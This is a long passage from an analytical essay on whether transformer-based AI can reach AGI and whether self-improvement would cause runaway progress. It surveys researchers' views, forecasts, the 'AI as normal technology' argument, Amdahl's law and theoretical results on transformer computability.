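Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a different objection, though people who favour scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argued that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues restate this as the claim that if learning and planning are both kinds of search, more compute means more search and so more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

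In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that LLMs conflict with his own "bitter lesson" because they depend on human text. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he did not count predicting the next token as a goal because it does not change anything in the world. An LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. Sutton said that without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so the system cannot learn while it works. He wants agents that act, observe the results, receive rewards and keep adjusting throughout their lives, as animals do. Such agents would produce new experience for as long as they run, while the supply of human text is limited.

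Patel objected that a pretrained LLM could be the starting point for such learning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded. Sutton answered that researchers could always in principle have started from human knowledge and then added a scalable method, but that in practice they became attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who started without it.

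The labs have since put much more effort into Patel's combination. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Sutton therefore looks partly right, since developers found that imitation was not enough. His prediction that starting from human text would be a trap looks weaker, because the combination keeps producing better models. But the learning still happens mostly on practice tasks before release, after which the parameters are frozen.

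Genewein and colleagues also describe a technical problem that supports Sutton's view. A record of somebody else's actions can lack the information needed to learn how to act. Suppose a model trains on reports by mechanics who replace a pump only after hearing it rattle, but the reports do not mention the rattle. The model learns that replaced pumps were faulty. Working alone, it may write "replace the pump" and then treat its own words as evidence that the pump is faulty. An agent that replaced pumps itself and saw which cars then ran would soon correct the mistake.

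An agent that kept learning on the job for months, with a pretrained LLM still at its core, would be strong evidence against Sutton's view. An agent that started without human text and overtook LLMs across many fields would confirm it. He based his 2025 position on ideas he had held for decades, so a good year for LLMs was unlikely to change it.

### Hassabis and Vinyals on what is missing

Hassabis's company builds one of the leading families of LLMs, and he expects LLMs to be part of AGI. At Davos he said "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and named the gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Kahn reports that he put AGI "five to 10 years" away, though in another session he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade.

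His forecast then shortened quickly. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called compute the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he said two to three years. Between January and October the early end of his range moved from about 2031 to late 2028, and the late end from about 2036 to late 2029. Kanchwala cautions that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size and timing of each change are uncertain, but the forecast clearly shortened.

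In October, Hassabis was still using the same definition of AGI, so he had not reached his new forecast by lowering his standard. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still thought AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and producing original ideas. He named the same two gaps at MIT on 3 December, in a conversation that Zewe's *What does it mean to be a scientist* (2026) also describes. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, said that AGI might be only a few years away. According to the Chinese transcript in 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said that models excel at some very hard tasks but get basic ones wrong, and that posing a problem like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

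The list Hassabis gave in December is shorter than the one from January, but this doesn't show that the other gaps have closed, since "consistency" may be a broader name for some of them. The shorter timeline is also compatible with a need for breakthroughs. A person can think that two ideas are missing and that thousands of well-funded researchers, with AI to help them, will find both by 2029. Anyone who cites Hassabis as a sceptic about LLMs should therefore also cite his dates, which are close to those of many people who think no new idea is necessary.

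Hassabis has also been wrong before about what AI needs. He told the MIT audience that he had expected language to be much harder than it turned out to be, because he thought a system would first have to develop a deep understanding of abstract concepts. The parts that look essential now could likewise prove unnecessary, or emerge from more training.

If a model of today's design passed his Einstein Test, his claim about originality would be wrong. The claim about "one or two breakthroughs" is harder to test, because people can call almost any improvement a breakthrough afterwards. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which gave LLMs much of their ability to reason, might have counted as one if somebody had predicted it in 2022.

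Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, holds a similar view. Around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, The Decoder reported him as saying that models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning was becoming more general. He said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

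The second of these is now hard to maintain for mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. His argument about learning from experience is stronger. It would be weakened if a released model became steadily better at a job over several months, without its developer retraining it and without relying mainly on saved notes.

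### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a smaller lab. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said the field advanced through research from 2012 to 2020 and through scaling from 2020 to 2025, because companies had a recipe that reliably produced better results with more compute and data. He thought the field was now returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

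Sutskever's main evidence was the gap between how models score on tests and how useful they are. A model might fix a bug and introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career. He argued that models resemble the first student because developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, and the skills carry over poorly to other work. He thought the fundamental problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

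Shortly afterwards Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. That puts him closer to Hassabis than to LeCun. He gave a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that can learn as well as a human, much longer than Hassabis's current range. Sutskever's company has far less compute than the largest labs and stands to gain if ideas matter more than scale, while the heads of those labs stand to gain if scale matters more.

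Sutskever's view implies that models will keep needing far more practice than people to master something new. Evidence that scaling alone narrowed this gap would count strongly against it. For example, a model might learn an unfamiliar company's procedures from the same few weeks of examples as a new employee, then handle cases the examples did not cover. Agents that complete long software tasks are weaker evidence against it, because developers train models heavily on software.

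### Which additions count as a new approach

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, defines the current approach as a pretrained and further trained transformer with fixed parameters, plus longer reasoning, document retrieval and tools. The report asserts a "relatively broad consensus" that this combination is insufficient for AGI, even by its own median-human standard. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that pretraining alone is not enough.

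But the report treats most of the missing parts as "evolutions" of the current approach, because large communities are already working on them with the best models. It reserves "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes such as completely new architectures or ways of training. The parts named by the critics fall on both sides of that line:

| Missing part | Who stresses it | How Genewein and colleagues treat it |
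|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Hassabis, Vinyals, Sutton | Evolution |
| Longer memory | Hassabis | Evolution |
| World models | LeCun | Evolution if they emerge in or join current systems, possible shift if explicit |
| Reinforcement learning from the start, in place of pretraining on text | Sutton | Paradigm shift |
| Forming new concepts from raw data | Hassabis, as originality | Possible barrier that may require a shift |

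The last row refers to the report's "abstraction barrier". Models learn concepts such as force and causality ready-made from human language, but people took millennia to extract them from observation. According to the report, it is highly improbable that a model trained on an equally vast amount of text from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack even calculus. If so, models may recombine human ideas faster than people can but be unable to produce fundamentally new ones. Nobody has run that experiment at full scale, and it would be hard because so little text survives from before Newton.

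Other problems could force a larger change, especially if they prevent developers from relying on large data sets collected in advance. The report lists hallucinations, instructions that attackers hide in a model's input, and poor handling of uncertainty. It notes that all three have improved with newer models but leaves open whether that will continue.

The report's term "evolution" is also broad enough to cover replacing the transformer. Its examples include Mamba and S4, which process sequences without the attention mechanism that defines a transformer and need less computation on long texts. If AGI ran on such a design, the labs could reasonably say their approach had evolved smoothly, but so could critics who said transformers had not been enough. The effect on the race would depend on whether the leading labs could keep using their models, data and chips. They probably could if continual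 learning were added to an existing model. A system trained from scratch on its own experience would make their text data and pretrained models less valuable, though the chips would still be useful.

### The AAAI survey

The figure critics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025, its presidential panel on the future of AI research published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

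That wording does not separate the two claims. LeCun would answer "very unlikely" because he thinks LLMs are the wrong approach. Somebody who thinks LLMs need only a better memory could give the same answer, since adding a memory is not scaling up. Hassabis could have given it too, and he now expects AGI by about 2029. The question does not mention transformers, and respondents had to decide whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were a few months old when the survey came out. To learn what researchers think about transformers with additions, a survey would have to ask whether a system built around a transformer, with any added memory and learning methods, could meet a stated definition of AGI.

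The sample also limits what the 76 percent can show, because the respondents chose to take part and AAAI's community includes many people who work on logic, planning and other methods that compete with LLMs for attention and money. Their work may make them better judges of what LLMs lack, or more inclined to think that LLMs lack something. The answers are at least 20 months old, and Genewein and colleagues cite no survey for the consensus they describe in 2026, so their report can't show whether the figure has changed.

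## The view that progress will stay gradual and leads will fade

People can expect AI to become very capable, even with transformers, and still reject the idea of a runaway loop. Some argue that parts of AI research will stay slow however much the rest speeds up. Others argue that the world outside the lab will change slowly whatever happens inside it. They can accept that automated research could produce superhuman systems within a year or two and still think those systems will take decades to transform the economy. The case for racing depends mostly on how fast research moves in the lab, so slow adoption in offices and hospitals weakens it less than slow research would.

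### From the lab to the economy

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It appeared in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They distinguish four processes, each with its own speed limit: invention (new methods, such as LLMs), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads).

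Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factories gained only when their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

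Part of their argument applies to the development of AI too. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two resulting delays. Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

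If most skills are like driving, no lab can build a general superintelligence in isolation, however fast its researchers work. But AI research itself may be closer to chess, since a failed experiment wastes compute but injures nobody. The argument therefore casts less doubt on a self-improvement loop confined to AI research than on the claim that automated AI research would soon make models better at everything else.

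Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that self-improvement might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they said their thesis would hold even if AI could improve its own design, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and thinks it will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do.

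When members of that project asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. Their newsletter's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) relays the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy: growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures fit their answer so far, but they do little to separate the two views, because somebody who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 would also have predicted ordinary statistics in spring 2026.

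Two of their other predictions are easier to test. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed them at either task, it would undermine the claim that few real-world tasks resemble chess.

### Friction inside the lab

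In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models already help to improve themselves. But a runaway loop would also require models to keep improving without outside help, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction within AI labs to prevent all three, making progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

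Some of the friction arises because agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

Each extra agent also helps less than the last. A researcher may get a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, companies ration research computers worth billions of dollars, and Lambert expects human leaders to keep deciding which projects get them.

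An experiment in August 2026 supports the point about narrow research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

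The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A different model in a different harness made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

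The result is based on only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, had publicly argued for gradual progress. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which labs have since replaced. The result also matters less if AI progress is mostly hard work for small gains, as Dean Ball thinks, because people could then keep choosing the questions.

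Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, that "lossy" improvement would last a few years, and that AI would not take the jobs of top AI researchers any time soon. He allowed that models might meanwhile pass a common test of AGI, the ability to replace most remote workers. The first prediction has held up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled fits poorly with the forecast of linear progress, but it would be consistent with a large one-off gain from automating engineering. A second doubling without a comparable increase in staff or compute would be much harder for Lambert to explain.

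Lambert also doubted that automation would produce a new paradigm, such as continual learning. AI has made original discoveries by solving open problems in mathematics, where a proof can confirm the answer, but it has not yet made a comparable advance in how to build AI.

### Amdahl's law and the slow tenth

The limit on a process that AI only partly automates has a name, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

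1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 10 days.

A lab that kept up a ninefold speedup for a year would still make nine years of progress at the old pace, which is an intelligence explosion by most definitions. The law therefore does not rule one out, but the outcome depends on how much of the work stays slow, and for how long.

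A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The answer matters because the slow part of the project limits the overall speedup. Making the automated 90 percent 1,000 times faster rather than 100 times faster would raise that speedup only from 9.2 times to 9.9 times. Making the slow 10 percent ten times faster instead would raise it to about 53 times. A lab therefore has a strong incentive to automate whatever is still slow.

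In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic checked past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People had missed those bugs, so AI can add to human review. But before a lab removes human reviewers, it needs to know how many of the bugs they catch the AI would miss, and Anthropic's check did not measure that.

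The bottleneck may then move to choosing what to do. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people at the labs still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Labs leave some of this work to people because models do it badly, and some because they want a check on the models. They could drop the checks quickly if a rival seemed about to pull ahead, but the models' judgement may take years to improve.

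### Whether growth could keep accelerating

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes that a singularity would follow. He points out that ordinary exponential growth is too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

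Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often flattens out. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He expects AI progress to slow too, because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and chips run into limits of energy, money and physics.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has consistently grown exponentially.

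They now have a candidate measure in the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic says its models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, a 180-fold increase. The general trend also sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. This appears to meet Thorstad's challenge, though a task that takes twice as long does not necessarily need twice the intelligence.

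Thorstad would probably reply as he did to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had cited Alan Turing's invention of the computer as evidence that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what people design. Thorstad answered that one moment of fast growth early in a field's history cannot show that growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Two good years for coding agents cannot show that either. He predicts that growth will slow at some point but gives no date, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute his prediction.

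The case for racing can hold despite most of this, because it doesn't require intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude. A year of rapid growth, even if progress then levelled off, might be enough to put one lab far ahead. In the October 2025 Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad, a philosopher, discussed why defenders of the singularity retreat to weaker claims when challenged. That is a fair complaint about an argument for vastly superhuman machines, but the weaker claim is what matters to a lab deciding whether to slow down.

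Other kinds of explosion remain possible even if growth is not hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, found that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each cycle of self-improvement would have to take rapidly less time, approaching zero. It also identified growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

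### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea that a mind could keep improving by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that intelligence is "necessarily part of a broader system" and criticises the picture of a "brain in jar". He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. If he is right, a better brain gains little unless its body, tools and culture improve too.

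Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and that some methods exploit many more of them than others. Laplace's rule of succession is an example. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss of a coin a probability of heads of

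(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads at about two thirds. The rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always says 73 percent. A person who can also notice when heads and tails alternate is more general still. A system can therefore become more general without being good at every conceivable problem, which answers the argument from the theorem.

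It does not settle how much a mind depends on its surroundings. On that question, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human. But unlike most human activities, Go has rules that fit in a short program, so the software had everything it needed to practise.

Chollet described the AI of 2017 as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", which was accurate then, but the same models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. His point about surroundings has held up better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed a better harness to reach a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began. However, a harness is software, which AI can rewrite. Dependence on surroundings would slow a self-improvement loop much more if the surroundings that matter are laboratories, customers and institutions.

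### How long a lead would last

A lead fades only if the follower learns from the leader or moves faster. If both labs progress steadily at the same rate, one that is three months behind stays three months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter in May 2026 that followers do catch up, because the core techniques are well known and adversaries, especially countries, "can match frontier capabilities within months". Their distinction between methods and products supports the same conclusion. A lab that finds a better method first still has to build a useful product with it and persuade people to change how they work, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime.

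Lambert's position is more mixed. He sees two or perhaps three labs consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. Leads within that group could stay short while the group pulls away from everyone else. The AI Futures Project found only a small gap between the top American labs, which is consistent with short leads within the group.

If this view is right, a lab that spent three extra months on safety tests would lose sales and perhaps some customers, but it could catch up. It would still face commercial pressure to skip the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to cut corners when the harm falls on others, as steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, and they think regulating each industry can stop them.

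## What a transformer can compute and what it can learn

The case for racing assumes that systems built on transformers can become generally intelligent. Whether they can is partly a mathematical question, because a transformer is defined exactly enough for computer scientists to prove things about what it can compute. They have shown that some simple-looking problems are probably beyond any transformer that answers immediately, and that most of these limits disappear when it can write down its steps or use an outside memory. The proofs don't show whether training will find a solution that exists, or whether anyone can afford to run it.

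### Why one pass through the network is limited

Each layer of a transformer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that depends on the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. Since the number of layers is fixed, a problem with a long chain of such steps can require more layers than the transformer has.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits built from threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. It proves that these circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, with a depth (the longest path through the circuit) that stays fixed however long the input is. Longer inputs may require more gates, but the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

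The proof assumes that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. For a million tokens, log n is about 20. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is more restrictive on very long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to far higher precision than is practical. The limit applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve small cases of a problem outside TC⁰. It also applies only to a model that does not read its own earlier output, and every chatbot reads its earlier output from its second token onwards.

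Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have a similar weakness. If so, the property that made transformers efficient to train at scale also limits them.

### Five people and a thousand swaps

The standard example is a list of swaps among five objects. Suppose five people have rooms 1 to 5 and then trade:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve |
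|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cleo swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Eve swap | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Order matters. If Ben and Cleo had swapped first, Ben would have ended up in room 1 instead of room 3.

A machine that works in parallel can merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers in a transformer is fixed. With four objects or fewer, there are shortcuts that avoid the extra rounds. With five or more, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe,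 but have not proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve the swap problem in one pass for lists of every length.

This limit may be very remote in practice. If each round of merging took two layers, a 100-layer network could handle 2⁵⁰ swaps, about a million billion. Trained models fail much sooner. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B two rearrangements of five items and asked for the result. Without written steps, the model was right 3% of the time and usually repeated the latest rearrangement. The theorem cannot explain this failure, since a deep network can easily combine two rearrangements, but training had not produced a method for doing so without writing out the steps.

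When the same model wrote out its steps, it was right 96 times in 100. It also made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, but with 256 it got the whole sequence right in only one of four attempts.

Lee then tested stronger models on documents with 1,000 room swaps, five documents per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by written reasoning alone, while four other models solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning, or 28 per swap. One mistake usually ruins the final answer, so a model must average no more than about one error per 9,500 swaps to have a 90 percent chance of success. The sample is small, and Lee's company has developed a competing method, but the successes show that trained transformers can carry out a thousand dependent steps.

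### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out its reasoning can record the five current room numbers after every swap, so the next pass through the network needs only those numbers and the next swap. Five people can be arranged in 120 ways, so each update is small, and the number of layers no longer limits how many swaps the model can track.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much transformers gain from different amounts of intermediate writing. The last row of this table comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

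| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, including the swaps |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in such a number of steps |
| No limit | Anything a computer with unlimited memory can |

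The positive results assume idealised attention and a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. They also show only what is possible with perfectly chosen parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for that many steps is probably impractical, even when the number of steps grows only as a power of n.

This rules out the simplest version of the fixed-depth argument against transformers reaching AGI. Critics can no longer conclude from the number of layers alone that a reasoning model cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. They have to show that models fail to learn the necessary steps or need too many of them.

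### A single transformer and an agent with memory

The last row of the table describes Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, on inputs of any length. A Turing machine is the simple machine with an endless paper tape that Alan Turing used to define computation. Several papers have proved that transformers are Turing complete, but a 2026 paper proved the opposite.

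*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) explains most of the conflict. Many of the positive proofs let the model's numerical precision or its context window (the amount of text it can read at once) grow with the input. This amounts to using a different transformer for each input length, whereas a company releases one model with a fixed window. Once the text outgrows the window, the software around the model, called the harness, has to select what the model reads next, and the selection method determines what the system can compute. If the harness keeps replacing old text with a short summary, as coding agents do when they compact a long session, the system has only a fixed amount of working memory. If it slides the window along a growing text, the working memory can grow in proportion to the input. If the harness can run programs, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of what the transformer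 does.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved the negative result for one fixed transformer, even with written reasoning, in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026). Their first argument concerns finite precision. Each time another 1 is added to the sum 1 + 1 + 1, the correct answer changes. But eventually the numbers that encode positions start to repeat and tiny attention weights round to zero, so the model can no longer distinguish one sum from the next.

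Their second argument holds even with unlimited precision. In a long text, each token gets only a small share of the attention. If one token changes, the output of a transformer with L layers changes by at most

C (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where n is the length of the text and C depends on the network. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. But changing one digit in a long sum should change the answer, so a model that has to prefer the right token by a fixed margin must eventually fail. Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues proved that training has zero probability of producing a fully correct model, provided that its parameters come out somewhat random and there are few enough acceptable ways to write the reasoning.

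These limits, too, may apply only to extremely long texts. With 50 layers and C equal to 1, the bound drops below 1 only for texts of more than 10¹¹⁹ tokens, which no frontier model will process. A system can also be useful without being Turing complete, as a laptop with fixed memory is.

In the same paper, Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent with finite-precision transformers can be Turing complete. One transformer decides whether to continue, a second carries out the next small step, and simple tools write the result to a memory that can grow without limit. The two transformers can be the same network with different prompts. Qiao and colleagues also tested three models on arithmetic expressions. On expressions with 30 operations, working step by step with a memory raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points over a single request. On short expressions, it sometimes lowered accuracy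 because there were more chances to make a mistake.

The proof constructs an agent by hand, with parameters chosen for the task, so it does not show whether training would produce an agent that correctly decomposes an unfamiliar problem. It also does not settle whether a single transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete without any of the extra conditions, though that matters little for real machines.

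### Learning a rule that the data leaves out

Another objection to transformers is that they only interpolate, handling each new case by its similarity to cases they have seen. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built a small test where interpolation must give the wrong answer.

The data are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell and its two neighbours determine its next value, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model is never trained on the result for 111, one of the eight possible patterns. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all lead to 0, so a method based on similarity wrongly predicts 0 for 111. Gray proved that this happens for a wide range of standard methods.

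Training still provided indirect evidence of the hidden answer. The model had to predict several time steps in a row, using its own predictions as the next input, so a wrong guess about 111 caused errors in later cells that the training did check. A two-layer transformer recovered the hidden answer in 47 of 60 longer training runs and 8 of 80 shorter ones. Analysis of the most successful models confirmed that they were computing the rule itself. In a related test with a more complicated rule, all 10 runs succeeded when the model predicted several steps, and none did when it predicted only one.

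Gray found a similar effect with ordinary next-token training. The models had to identify pairs of operations on small whole numbers, including one pair that was missing from the training data. On four such pairs that Gray studied closely, average accuracy ranged from about 25 to 73 percent, compared with at most 18 percent for the similarity-based methods.

This refutes the claim that the architecture makes interpolation unavoidable. It does not show that a frontier model finds new rules in messy text, and the test was made easier by the fact that the visible data completely determined the missing answer. Working out an entry in a table of eight is much easier than inventing the concepts for a new physical theory, which is the ability Hassabis's Einstein Test is meant to probe.

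### What training finds and what anyone can afford

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem means only that suitable parameters exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied when a method learned from short examples also works on longer ones. They proved that, under an idealised model of learning with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, written reasoning extends reliably to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰. Under these assumptions, a model trained on short examples cannot learn to use the extra power that written reasoning provides in theory.

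The difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. To update a value, a model has to look up the most recent one among many earlier entries that look alike. Kraus and colleagues proved that the barrier disappears if every position has its own label, or "signpost", and the model writes down each change in a suitable form. Such labels also helped in their experiments. Lee's room swaps came in numbered lines, which may have helped the leading models in the same way.

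Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that transformers which generalise to longer inputs can compute anything computable. For arbitrary inputs, however, their proof adds a special encoding of the relative positions of tokens. A small engineering change can thus affect whether a transformer can learn a problem, so any claim about what transformers in general can or cannot learn calls for caution.

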